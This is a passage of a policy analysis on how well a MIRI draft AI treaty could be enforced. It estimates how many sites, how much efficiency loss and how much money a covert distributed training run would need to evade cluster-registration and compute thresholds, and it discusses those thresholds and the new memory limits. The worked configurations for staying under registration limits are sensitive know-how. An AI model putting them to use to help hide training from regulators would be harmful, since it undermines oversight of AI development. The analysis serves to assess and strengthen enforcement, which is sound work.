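*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind used its own methods to train a 12-billion-parameter model across data centres in four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation.

Google's quality comparisons are better controlled than Covenant-72B's. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* compared eight replicas with ordinary data parallelism on models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, and the scores were close at every size. After training on a trillion tokens, the 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on text tests, against 70.1 for data parallelism. In another experiment, training began with four replicas and at times used as many as 16, with no loss in test scores.

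Some of the more striking numbers, however, come from simulations. DeepMind simulated chip failures in clusters of up to 2.4 million chips but ran the experiments on thousands of chips. The bandwidth comparison is also simulated, with Decoupled DiLoCo needing 0.84 gigabits per second across eight data centres and data parallelism needing 198. Even 0.84 gigabits per second is eight times the bandwidth Rahman assumed for a covert site.

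The largest of these low-communication runs was probably one in China. Li and colleagues, from institutions including the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the National University of Defense Technology, a military university, trained a 100-billion-parameter model for 33 days on up to nine clusters with more than 10,000 AI chips. The clusters' combined rated speed was about 3,300 H100-equivalents. If all of them ran throughout at 25% to 40% of that speed, the run would have used roughly 2 to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five to eight times as much as Covenant-72B and more than the MIRI draft's legal limit.

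A central server combined the clusters' updates, which added less than 6% to training time. The clusters failed 41 times, 31 of them in one newly built cluster. In a separate test on a small model, clusters of unequal speed failed to produce a working model when each sent its updates as soon as they were ready. The model learned normally after Li and colleagues had the server adjust for unstable updates.

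This training could not have been done over home connections, because each exchange of the full model moved about 400 gigabytes, which would take nine hours at 100 Mbit/s. The sites were also large. Even the least powerful cluster had 448 chips, equivalent to about 230 H100s, or 14 times the MIRI registration threshold.

Large companies can also link data centres without low-communication methods, if the network is fast enough. NVIDIA trained its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 on about 3,000 chips in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, at over 96% of the speed it got from a single data centre. When Google trained Gemini 2.5, it merged results between nearby buildings after every step, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* Shilov (2026) reported in November that power and cooling limits are now pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond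 single data centres (*Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data*). Epoch AI consider sites like these easy to track, partly because dedicated fibre-optic cables connect them.

### Growth since 2020

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest volunteer pretraining runs used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less than the largest commercial runs, such as xAI's Grok 4. It also found that the computation used in decentralised projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training grew about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, volunteer runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

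The volunteer runs of 2026 have fallen behind that trend. Continued 20-fold growth would have led to a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2026. Covenant-72B used a twentieth of that, and it was already in progress when Epoch AI made their estimate. Pluralis-8B was smaller than INTELLECT-1. If frontier runs have kept growing fivefold a year, the gap between them and volunteer runs is now several thousandfold.

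The gap in speed may also have been wider than it seemed. Epoch AI put the network behind Covenant-72B at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 300 times below a frontier data centre. That is close to the combined rated 8-bit speed of all the participating chips. But at 21 minutes a round, Covenant-72B would have needed about 80 days to process its training text, which implies a speed of 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and a gap of more than 4,000-fold.

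Epoch AI doubted that volunteer projects would gather enough chips to reach the frontier this decade, though it thought communication could be reduced much further. The largest volunteer computing project ever, Folding@home, which simulates proteins, peaked at a speed that would allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. This limit has little bearing on a covert run by a government, which would buy its chips instead of relying on volunteers to lend them.

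### How a secret run would differ

Publicly known training runs are much better evidence that small evasions are feasible than that large ones are. In Rahman's simulation, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs two sites, and volunteers and Google have already trained across many more than that. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs 34 sites, which is not far beyond Covenant-72B's 20 replicas. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 4,700 sites. Even if sites worked in pairs, that would mean more than 2,000 replicas, over a hundred times as many as in Covenant-72B.

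This evidence matters most for a strict agreement. All four volunteer pretraining runs, from Pluralis-8B to Covenant-72B, fall between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the range in which the MIRI draft requires approval and monitoring. A cheater would need only about twice the training compute of Covenant-72B to pass 10²⁴ FLOP. None of the four runs comes near the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

In some ways a secret organiser would have an easier job than Covenant AI or Pluralis. It could buy identical chips, would not need to check for participants who submit fake work, and would not lose a third of the updates to a selection system. It would also not have outside owners withdrawing their machines at will.

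However, the public projects had help that a secret one would lack. They could replace a broken machine by letting in the next applicant. At Pluralis, 612 internet addresses asked to join and only 208 ever got in. A secret organiser would have to keep spares or send someone to repair the machine. The public projects also relied on outside services, such as Covenant-72B's cloud storage, whose operators could see the accounts and traffic.

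Because the volunteer runs were public, their records include good measurements of speed and model quality but no test of whether an authority could have found the sites.

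## How much efficiency dispersal costs

Researchers have run controlled comparisons of dispersed and single-cluster training only on small models, so the efficiency lost in a large covert run has to be extrapolated. Rahman built a simulator that takes the total FLOP the chips perform and reduces it twice, first for losses in combining the sites' work and then for the limited size of the model that a site can hold.

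### Four losses from working apart

The first reduction is a multiplication:

C_local = C_throughput × η

C_throughput is the FLOP performed. C_local, the *local-equivalent* compute, is what a single cluster would have needed for the same result. The training efficiency η is a number between 0 and 1, and Rahman obtains it by multiplying four factors:

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

η_H covers infrequent exchange. Rahman models this loss as η_H = 1 − α·log₁₀(H), where H is, as before, the number of steps between exchanges. For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so exchanging every 50 steps wastes about 9% of the computation. Across the simulated runs, this loss is between 2% and 10%.

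η_comp covers compression. Rahman sets it at 0.99 for updates compressed 150 times, based on Covenant-72B's test results, which are too loosely controlled to distinguish a loss of 1% from one of 10%.

η_rep covers the averaging of many replicas and is usually the largest loss. Each replica sees different text and finds its own way to a lower error. Two replicas can both reach good sets of parameters whose average is worse than either, much as the midpoint between two valleys may lie on a ridge. The factor runs from 0.90 with few replicas down to 0.15 with many. Rahman assumes that larger models suffer less.

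η_act covers the compression of activations and applies only when several sites share one replica. With pessimistic values, a chain of eight sites keeps only 56% of its computation, so the simulator's cheapest large runs use pairs.

### Training a model that is too small

The second reduction, χ, concerns model size. For any amount of training compute, there is a best balance between parameters and text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers estimated it at about 20 tokens per parameter, a result known as Chinchilla after their model. Under that rule, D = 20N, so the formula C = 6 × N × D becomes C = 120 × N², and a model with twice the parameters should get four times the compute.

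A covert organiser can't follow the rule for long, because memory limits the size of the model. Extra computation then has to go into *overtraining*, which means training the same model on more text than the rule recommends. Rahman therefore calculates a quality-adjusted figure:

C_quality = C_local × χ

This is the computation that a single cluster, free to choose the best model size, would need to match the covert model.

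### What the simulator finds

Rahman's main results assume sites of at most 16 H100-equivalents, 100 Mbit/s connections and 740 days of training. The costs include chips, servers and networking, but not buildings, electricity or staff. The table lists the cheapest set-up that reaches each target in local-equivalent compute. The totals for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Target (FLOP) | Sites | Efficiency η | Size penalty χ | Quality-adjusted FLOP | Hardware cost |
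|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.6 million |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ (DeepSeek-V3) | 7 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $6.3 million |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | $31 million |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 101 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | $91 million |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | $441 million |
| 6.6 × 10²⁵ (GPT-5) | 2,880 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | $2.3 billion |
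| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $3.8 billion |

Four of the seven set-ups use chips with unusually large memory. MIRI has since added a memory limit to its draft to try to remove this advantage, and explains the change in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026).

The row for 10²⁵ FLOP can be checked by hand:

1. 34 sites with 16 Nvidia GH200 chips each make 544 chips.
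2. Each chip is rated at 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, and 740 days are about 64 million seconds, so at full speed the chips would perform 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
3. Multiplying by the efficiency of 0.37 leaves 2.5 × 10²⁵.
4. The table gives 1.0 × 10²⁵, so the chips must be running at about 40% of their rated speed.

Without the efficiency loss, about 200 of the same chips in one cluster could do the same training (544 × 0.37), for around $11 million. Dispersal therefore means this organiser needs 2.7 times as many chips. Rahman rounds this to three and does not consider it a serious obstacle.

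The assumption that the chips run at 40% of their rated 8-bit speed may be too optimistic. They are twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so 40% of the 8-bit rating equals 80% of the 16-bit rating. Meta got 38–41% of the 16-bit rating when it trained its largest Llama 3 model, and Covenant-72B's sites got about 23%. Some of the difference should disappear if the organiser can train in 8 bits. But 34 sites that ran only as fast as Covenant-72B's would reach about 3 × 10²⁴ local-equivalent FLOP in two years, less than a third of the target.

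The same check on the last row shows a much larger loss. Its 4,706 sites have 16 H100s each, or 75,296 chips in total. If those chips deliver only 10²⁶ FLOP after an efficiency of 0.39, they must be running at less than 3% of their rated speed. This is probably because the set-up splits each replica between two sites, which must exchange activations over a slow connection at every step. The efficiency figure accounts for partly wasted work but not for time spent waiting. One cluster running at 40% of rated speed would need only about 2,000 H100s, costing $100 million. Dispersal therefore takes about 38 times as many chips at this scale, although an efficiency of 0.39 suggests a factor of 2.5.

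### Crossing a threshold and matching a model

Legal thresholds apply to all the FLOP a run performs, even if dispersal wastes most of them. In Rahman's scenario, one site performs about 8 × 10²³ FLOP in 740 days. Two sites would exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴, and thirteen would exceed the European threshold of 10²⁵. The 34 sites in the table together perform 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Training a model as good as the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold implies takes far more sites and money. After both reductions, the 34-site run is equivalent to 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and tripling the sites to 101 raises this only to 7.8 × 10²⁴. The first run in the table to exceed a quality-adjusted 10²⁵ FLOP uses 625 sites and costs $441 million.

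The gap is widest for the largest run, which uses 4,706 sites and costs $3.8 billion. A single cluster could produce an equally good model with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the training compute of GPT-4. On the simulator's assumptions, a little over 400 H100s in one building could do that in the same two years for about $21 million. An agreement that forces a cheater to disperse would therefore make a model at this level roughly 180 times as expensive.

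Rahman thinks the size penalty is too harsh when overtraining is modest. Over a model's lifetime, running it usually takes about as much computation as training it, to within a factor of ten. Developers who expect to use a model heavily therefore overtrain on purpose, because they want a small model that needs less computation per answer. Meta trained Llama 2 7B on nearly 290 tokens per parameter, some 14 times the Chinchilla ratio.

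There is good reason to discount the penalty in the 34-site run. It trains a model of 160 billion parameters with seven times the ideal amount of computation, and a developer with a single cluster might well have chosen something similar. At 10²⁶ FLOP the overtraining factor is 51, and the organiser can't avoid it because the model has to fit on a pair of sites, so the penalty is probably more accurate there.

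### How the loss grows with the number of replicas

Rahman fitted the efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 replicas and 16 billion parameters. The simulated runs use up to 250 times as many replicas and 10 to 300 times as many parameters. Rahman calls the extrapolations typically pessimistic, but the evidence on replica numbers only partly supports that.

Much of the calibration comes from Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, both with ordinary data parallelism and with DiLoCo on one, two, four and eight replicas, always exchanging every 30 steps. They searched for the best settings in each case and fitted a formula for the final loss L, where N is the number of parameters and M the number of replicas:

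L ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

The exponent on M is small, so eight replicas raise the loss by only 2.4% compared with one. But loss also falls very slowly as computation increases. Under the 20-token rule, C grows with N², so L is proportional to C^(−0.049), and doubling the computation lowers the loss by just 3.4%. Correcting a loss that is 1% too high therefore takes about 22% more computation. To reach the same loss as one replica, M replicas need M^0.24 times the computation, which is 1.6 times for 8 replicas, 2.3 times for 34 and about 9 times for 10,000.

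Epoch AI made a similar extrapolation from the same experiments. It estimated that going from one site to eight reduces efficiency by a factor of 1.5, and by "naively" continuing the trend, it got a factor of six for 10,000 sites. It added that an organiser can make up for this loss by training for longer or using more chips.

The formula agrees well with Rahman's smaller runs. For 34 replicas it implies an efficiency of 0.44 before the other losses, against Rahman's total of 0.37. It does not allow for the possibility that the penalty is smaller for large models, which would matter a great deal for a covert run. In the experiments, the penalty for eight replicas fell from 3.9% of the loss in the smallest model to 1.1% in the largest. Charles and colleagues then trained models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. Two replicas slightly outperformed data parallelism at both sizes, so Rahman's efficiency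 of 0.80 for two sites may be too low. A two-site run is the set-up that would break the strictest threshold. With four replicas, the penalty stopped shrinking, at 0.18% for 4 billion parameters and 0.29% for 10 billion. The small rise may be because the team predicted the settings for these two models instead of searching for them.

Two studies from 2026 went well beyond 16 replicas, and in both, plain DiLoCo did worse than the formula predicts. In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) trained a 512-million-parameter model on up to 96 replicas. With AdamW, the optimiser in standard DiLoCo, the loss with eight replicas was 1.7% higher than with data parallelism, the same as Charles and colleagues had measured at a similar size. The formula predicts a further rise of about 3% between 8 and 96 replicas, but the loss rose 10%. At 96 replicas it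 was 12% above data parallelism, equivalent to wasting about nine-tenths of the computation. This penalty is already larger than either extrapolation gives for 10,000 sites.

The choice of optimiser made a large difference. SPlus, a newer optimiser, spreads each replica's random errors evenly instead of letting them build up in a few directions, which makes averaging more effective. With 96 replicas, its loss was only 2.1% higher than with data parallelism, equivalent to needing about 1.5 times the computation. The factor rises to about 2.2 when the comparison is with SOAP, the best optimiser in the study without dispersal, which a single cluster could have used. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) improved the averaging step instead. On a model with 178 million parameters and 128 replicas, standard DiLoCo's loss was 16.5% higher than with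 data parallelism. A method called IsoLoCo, which evens out the averaged update so that a few strong directions do not dominate it, reduced the gap to 9.7%.

The models in these studies have hundreds of times fewer parameters than the 160 billion of a covert run, and the penalty shrinks as models grow. With AdamW and 64 replicas, it was 11% at 178 million parameters and 9% at 512 million. The experiments also divided a fixed batch of text among the replicas, so with 96 replicas each got only about 22,000 tokens per step, which made its updates noisy. Large runs use bigger batches. If 34 sites shared the 63 million tokens that DeepSeek-V3 processed per step, each would get almost 2 million. But if the 2,353 replicas of Rahman's largest run shared them, each would get about 27,000, not many more than in the experiment.

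That makes the efficiency of 0.39 in the last row look too high. It is slightly above the figure for 34 sites, even though there are 69 times as many replicas. The difference seems to come from H, since the large run exchanges every 3 steps instead of every 19 and the simulator evidently applies almost no penalty for averaging replicas that exchange often. Belilovsky and colleagues tested something close to this on their 178-million-parameter model. With 64 replicas and AdamW, averaging after every step still raised the loss by 9.6%, compared with 11.4% when replicas averaged every 30 steps. The two tests also differed in how they applied the average, so this isn't a clean comparison, but frequent exchange does not seem to eliminate the increase in loss. The formula of Charles and colleagues would put the efficiency for 2,353 replicas at about 0.16.

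Rahman's model seems about right, or a little pessimistic, for a handful of sites, but too optimistic for thousands of sites that use today's standard method. Better optimisers could recover much of the lost efficiency, but nobody has yet shown that they do so when combined with 150-fold compression, which DiLoCo's outer momentum is known to disturb.

### Longer gaps and late averages

The simulator's short intervals depend on sites exchanging updates with little overhead, and dozens of sites copying Covenant-72B's method would need much longer ones. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether larger models tolerate longer intervals better. Charles and colleagues tried intervals of up to 300 steps and found that large models tolerated them better than small ones, which is why Rahman's α falls as models grow. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues found that going to 1,000 steps did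 little harm to a model with 160 million parameters but noticeably hurt models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. Their smallest model was trained on different text, so size may not be the cause.

Better averaging also helps less when replicas synchronize less often. In Horoi and colleagues' tests with eight replicas, IsoLoCo's loss was 2.1% lower than DiLoCo's when replicas synchronized every 30 steps, but only 0.6% lower when they did so every 240 steps.

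The simulator does not account for the harm done when sites keep training during an exchange and apply the average late. *LACCO* (2026) compared several ways of doing this on a model with 134 million parameters. With two replicas, every method's loss was within 3% of ordinary DiLoCo's. With 16, the loss was 9.6% higher than DiLoCo's for a method in which each replica uses its own update until the average arrives, but within 0.4% for the paper's new method. An organiser would have to choose the method carefully, but could probably avoid most of the harm.

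Final loss may also understate the damage. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small chat model trained with DiLoCo reached a competitive pretraining loss, but the finished model scored worse on benchmarks. Google's larger models, trained with eight replicas, did about as well on such benchmarks as models trained with data parallelism. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports the same for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The drop in benchmark scores may therefore be limited to small models, though no one has tested this with more than a few replicas.

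### Faster and slower connections

Rahman also calculated the cheapest way to reach 10²⁵ local-equivalent FLOP at other connection speeds.

| Connection | Sites | Steps between exchanges | Efficiency η | Quality-adjusted FLOP | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbit/s | 3,082 | 4 | 0.42 | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | $2.8 billion |
| 30 Mbit/s | 168 | 61 | 0.15 | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | $119 million |
| 100 Mbit/s | 34 | 19 | 0.37 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | $31 million |
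| 300 Mbit/s | 23 | 7 | 0.54 | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | $19 million |
| 1,000 Mbit/s | 16 | 2 | 0.82 | 5.7 × 10²⁴ | $13 million |

Slowing the connection from 100 to 10 Mbit/s makes the run about 90 times more expensive. Speeding it up from 100 to 1,000 Mbit/s cuts the cost by more than half, to within about 30% of the cost of a run on a single cluster of H100s. The hardware at one site costs $700,000 or more, so an organiser could easily pay for a faster connection where one is available. In that respect, 100 Mbit/s is a cautious assumption.

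The cheaper runs do not produce better models, though. The simulator picks the cheapest way to reach a given local-equivalent total, ignoring the size penalty. At 300 Mbit/s it picks H100s, which have less memory than GH200s and limit the model to 91 billion parameters. The run costs $12 million less than the 100 Mbit/s version, but its effective computation after the size penalty is 30% lower.

### Enough text and enough time

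Overtraining uses a lot of text, and the simulator assumes an unlimited supply. Dividing the FLOP performed by six times the number of parameters gives about 28 trillion tokens for the 34-site run, nearly twice what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and about 235 trillion for the run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Rahman acknowledges that the largest runs need more text than anyone has so far assembled from the open web, and that repeating text brings diminishing returns. The size penalty does not include these diminishing returns, so the largest run is probably worth less than 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

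Rahman also assumes that all sites finish every round on time. Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B had one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, 544 chips would have a failure about every four days, and the affected site would lose time until someone repaired the hardware.

The two-year limit comes from a theoretical argument about when it pays to wait. If chips and methods improve fast enough, a developer who starts later with better ones will overtake a developer who is still running an old job. Epoch AI expressed this in 2022 as a maximum useful length:

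T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. Today these grow 1.37-fold, threefold and 3.5-fold a year, which gives a limit of about four and a half months. For a world under the MIRI draft, Rahman assumed yearly growth of 6%, 50% and 3%. As continuously compounded rates these are about 0.06, 0.41 and 0.03, which sum to roughly 0.5 and give a limit of 740 days.

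The long training run therefore depends on the agreement working well enough to slow progress. The formula also leaves out the risk of discovery. That risk grows with every month of operation, which gives an organiser a reason to use more sites and finish sooner, but each added site is another place where someone might notice the training.

The table's runs only just reach their own targets in 740 days. In six months, the 34 sites would perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the European threshold, and the two-site run about 4 × 10²³, below the MIRI limit. Rahman writes that even in six months the simulated configurations would exceed the relevant thresholds "by wide margins". That is true of the larger ones measured against the lower thresholds, but not of these runs measured against their own targets.

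Finishing sooner would require more sites, and each extra replica lowers the efficiency of all the others. If efficiency kept falling as it does between 7 and 34 sites, reaching a local-equivalent 10²⁴ FLOP in six months instead of two years would take about 9 sites and $8 million, up from 2 sites and $1.6 million. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in six months would take about 250 sites and $230 million, more than seven times the two-year cost.

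## Choosing how large a cluster must be before it is registered

Rahman's site counts all depend on MIRI's cluster threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. A lower threshold would force a cheater to use more sites, each too small to hold a large model. It would also require more law-abiding owners to register and authorities to look for smaller clusters, which are harder to find.

### How the threshold affects a cheater

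The table compares four thresholds from the cheater's point of view. The times use Scher and colleagues' assumption that H100s run at half their rated 8-bit speed. The model sizes are scaled from the 91 billion parameters that Rahman's simulator fits on 16 H100s. The ideal computation comes from the Chinchilla formula, C = 120 × N².

| Threshold (H100s) | Largest model one site can hold | Ideal training computation for that model | Time for one site to perform 10²⁴ FLOP | Sites needed to perform 10²⁵ FLOP in two years |
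|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 45 billion parameters | 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 4 years | 20 |
| 16 | 91 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 2 years | 10 |
| 64 | 364 billion | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 6 months | 3 |
| 1,000 | 5.7 trillion | 3.9 × 10²⁷ | 12 days | 1 |

(Rahman's chips run a little slower, so 10²⁵ FLOP takes 13 sites of 16 instead of 10.)

Doubling the threshold doubles a site's speed, but it also doubles the size of the model the site can hold, and a model twice as large ideally gets four times the training computation. Sixteen H100s can hold a model of the right size for a run of about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is also the MIRI draft's limit. For a larger run, the cheater must overtrain the model or split it across sites. With a threshold of 64 H100s, the cheater would not face that choice until about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With a threshold of 1,000, a cheater would have little reason to spread training across sites.

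Lowering the threshold from 16 to 8 would double the number of sites. Under the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted, doubling the number of replicas also increases the computation needed to reach the same loss by about 18%.

### Thresholds in US rules and treaty drafts

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal kept the order's figure of 10²⁰ operations per second but, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) pointed out, raised the network condition from 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) to 300. This would have excluded some clusters that the order covered, such as those linked at 200 Gbit/s. Rahman mistakenly gives 300 Gbit/s for the order as well.

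The proposal covered machines "transitively connected by data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s", so if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three count together. The 10²⁰ figure is a theoretical maximum "without sparsity", which excludes the higher speeds that manufacturers quote for calculations that skip zeros. The proposal does not specify a number format. 10²⁰ operations per second is about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic but about 50,000 in 8-bit. The MIRI draft avoids this ambiguity by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits, which gives an H100 about the same rating in either format.

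The Commerce Department wanted to know which companies could build the largest models, partly to judge whether the defence industry had access to them. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for training runs and clusters. Thresholds that high make sense for a rule that only collects information, but they would not prevent a hidden training run. A cluster just under the cluster threshold, running at half speed, could perform 10²⁶ FLOP, the order's threshold for reporting a training run, in little more than three weeks.

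The proposal was still unfinished in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. President Trump rescinded the underlying order two months later.

MIRI wants to prevent large runs as well as learn about them, and its threshold is about 6,000 times lower. In the current text, a covered chip cluster has "aggregate effective computing capacity or accelerator memory greater than 16 H100-equivalents", so a building can legally hold two standard eight-chip H100 servers without registration, but not three.

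Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also work at MIRI, suggested a still lower limit of 8 in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The figure is inferred from *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the treaty on the book's website, where a footnote describes 16 as twice the limit that the book calls clearly safe.

| Rule or proposal | Computing capacity | Further condition | Status |
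|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Over 10²⁰ operations per second | And networking over 100 Gbit/s | Rescinded January 2025 |
| Commerce Department proposal | Over 10²⁰ operations per second | And networking over 300 Gbit/s | Not in force |
| MIRI draft, 2025 text | Over 16 H100-equivalents | None on memory | Replaced in 2026 |
| MIRI draft, current text | Over 16 H100-equivalents | Or over 1,280 GB of chip memory | Proposal |
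| Yudkowsky and Soares | Over 8 H100s | None | Suggestion in a book |

### MIRI's reasons for choosing 16

Scher and colleagues started from their training-run thresholds. On their assumptions, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban begins. The owner of an unregistered cluster could therefore easily carry out a run that needed approval, but a banned run would be impractical.

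The two-year estimate is probably too short. At the speed Meta got from its chips when training its largest Llama 3 model, 16 H100s would need about five years.

The threshold gives much less protection against further training of existing models, which the draft also bans above 10²³ FLOP. A single site with 16 H100s could perform that much in 73 days. The cluster threshold would have to be 1.6 H100s for this ban to take as long to break as the ban on new models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, many of them openly released, so a cheater would have many models to start from.

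Cost and ownership also influenced the choice of threshold. Very few individuals own $500,000 worth of AI chips, and nobody would accidentally exceed the threshold by owning a few old games consoles.

Finally, smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues consider it easy to find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably fairly easy to find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that finding clusters below 100 may be quite difficult. One H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so the chips at a 16-chip site draw about as much as 16 homes.

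They rate fewer search methods as useful for smaller clusters. For domestic authorities, they rate satellite images very useful at 10,000 chips, somewhat useful at 1,000 and of no use at 100. They do not rate monitoring of electricity use as useful below 10,000 chips. At 16 chips, they rate even sales records and inspections only somewhat useful, but they still rate compulsory reporting, payments to owners who hand in chips, sting operations and monitoring of the black market very useful.

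Scher and colleagues say they chose a threshold of 16 partly because a lower one would be harder to enforce. They call their numbers best guesses and think the threshold might have to come down to 8.

### The case for a higher threshold

One online commenter thought that 16 was too low and suggested 64. The largest known training runs used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and at half its 16-bit speed a cluster of 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to match them. Those runs had not caused a catastrophe. The commenter therefore proposed a threshold at which an unregistered cluster would need about 50 years to train a model of that quality, allowing for a tenfold improvement in algorithms:

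5 × 10²⁶ / 10 = 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

5 × 10²⁵ FLOP / 50 years ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s ≈ 64 H100s at half speed

A member of MIRI's team replied that the disagreement was mostly about the training-run threshold. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 1/500 of the commenter's starting point, and 64 H100s could do that much computation in six months. They also recommended counting the chips' 8-bit speed, which would cut the commenter's figure from 50 years to 25.

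The allowance for better algorithms also looks too small. At the recent rate of about threefold a year, a tenfold improvement takes just over two years. At the 50% a year that Rahman assumes under the agreement, it takes less than six years. The calculation also assumes that each cluster works alone. Several sites with 64 H100s each could train a model together, and each site could hold a model almost as large as Llama 3.1 405B.

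Still, the commenter has a point about the threshold's purpose. Someone who thinks models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP are harmless has little reason to accept a threshold of 16. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and that setting the limit too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

### What registration costs a lawful owner

Under the Federal Register proposal, a company with a very large cluster would have had to email the Commerce Department every quarter and answer its questions within 30 days. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, or about 330 hours each if there were 15.

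The MIRI draft asks far more of far smaller owners:

- They would have to keep the chips in a declared facility, under continuous monitoring.
- Their government would have to submit a register of locations, quantities and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days.
- Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval.
- A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had certified its destruction.

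The smallest owners would face the most disruption. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they were, with monitoring added. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 would have to move into larger facilities, so a university laboratory with three eight-chip servers would have to give up its machine room, though it would still own the chips and could use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't think this is too burdensome, since cloud customers already work that way, and they suggest that governments could offer subsidised electricity or buy the chips.

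How many owners a threshold affects depends on how cluster sizes vary. Scher and colleagues model the sizes with a Pareto distribution, in which the number of clusters larger than x is proportional to x^(−a). Most clusters are small, and a few huge ones hold most of the chips. If a were 1, lowering the threshold from 16 to 8 would double the number of owners required to register but cover only a small additional share of the world's chips.

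The number of owners above a fixed threshold will also grow as chips get faster and cheaper. Eight Nvidia B200s equal about 18 H100s, so a laboratory that replaces its only eight-chip H100 server with a B200 server goes from half the limit of 16 H100-equivalents to above it. That much computing power cost $500,000 in 2025, and will cost about $100,000 by 2030 if computing per dollar keeps improving 1.37-fold a year.

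### Why the draft now limits memory too

Until 2026 the MIRI draft counted only computing capacity. That gave cheaters a reason to choose chips with a lot of memory, because memory limits the size of the model that a site can train. The table lists several kinds of hardware that Rahman considered and the largest number of each that stays within 16 H100-equivalents. The last two columns show how much of that hardware would still be legal under the new memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes (GB).

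| Chip | Chips at the old limit | Memory | Chips within 1,280 GB | Capacity left (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v6e | 17 | 544 GB | 17 | 16 |
| Nvidia H100 | 16 | 1,280 GB | 16 | 16 |
| Nvidia GH200 | 16 | 2,304 GB | 8 | 8 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 49 | 3,136 GB | 20 | 6.5 |
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 50 | 4,000 GB | 16 | 5 |

The A100, an older chip, was especially attractive to cheaters. Fifty A100s cost about $350,000, less than 16 H100s, and have three times the memory. They train at only half the speed of the 16 H100s because they don't support 8-bit arithmetic, but a cheater who wants a large model may accept that. Under the memory limit, a site can keep only 16 of the 50 A100s and loses two-thirds of its computing capacity.

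In April 2026, MIRI reported that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training "frontier-scale models" and requires five times as many sites. Rahman's May 2026 paper also gives about five times as many sites for a model of equal quality, but puts the extra cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run at roughly 50%. The paper's two figures are compatible if the cheater replaces each site of 50 A100s with five sites of 16, which takes 60% more chips. The paper's cost estimate is more useful because it refers to a specific run, whereas MIRI's post does not define "frontier-scale". By these estimates, a run that used to cost $31 million would cost between $46 million and $62 million, which would not stop a government or a large company. Rahman expects the main benefit to come from the additional sites, since each one needs equipment and staff that someone might notice.

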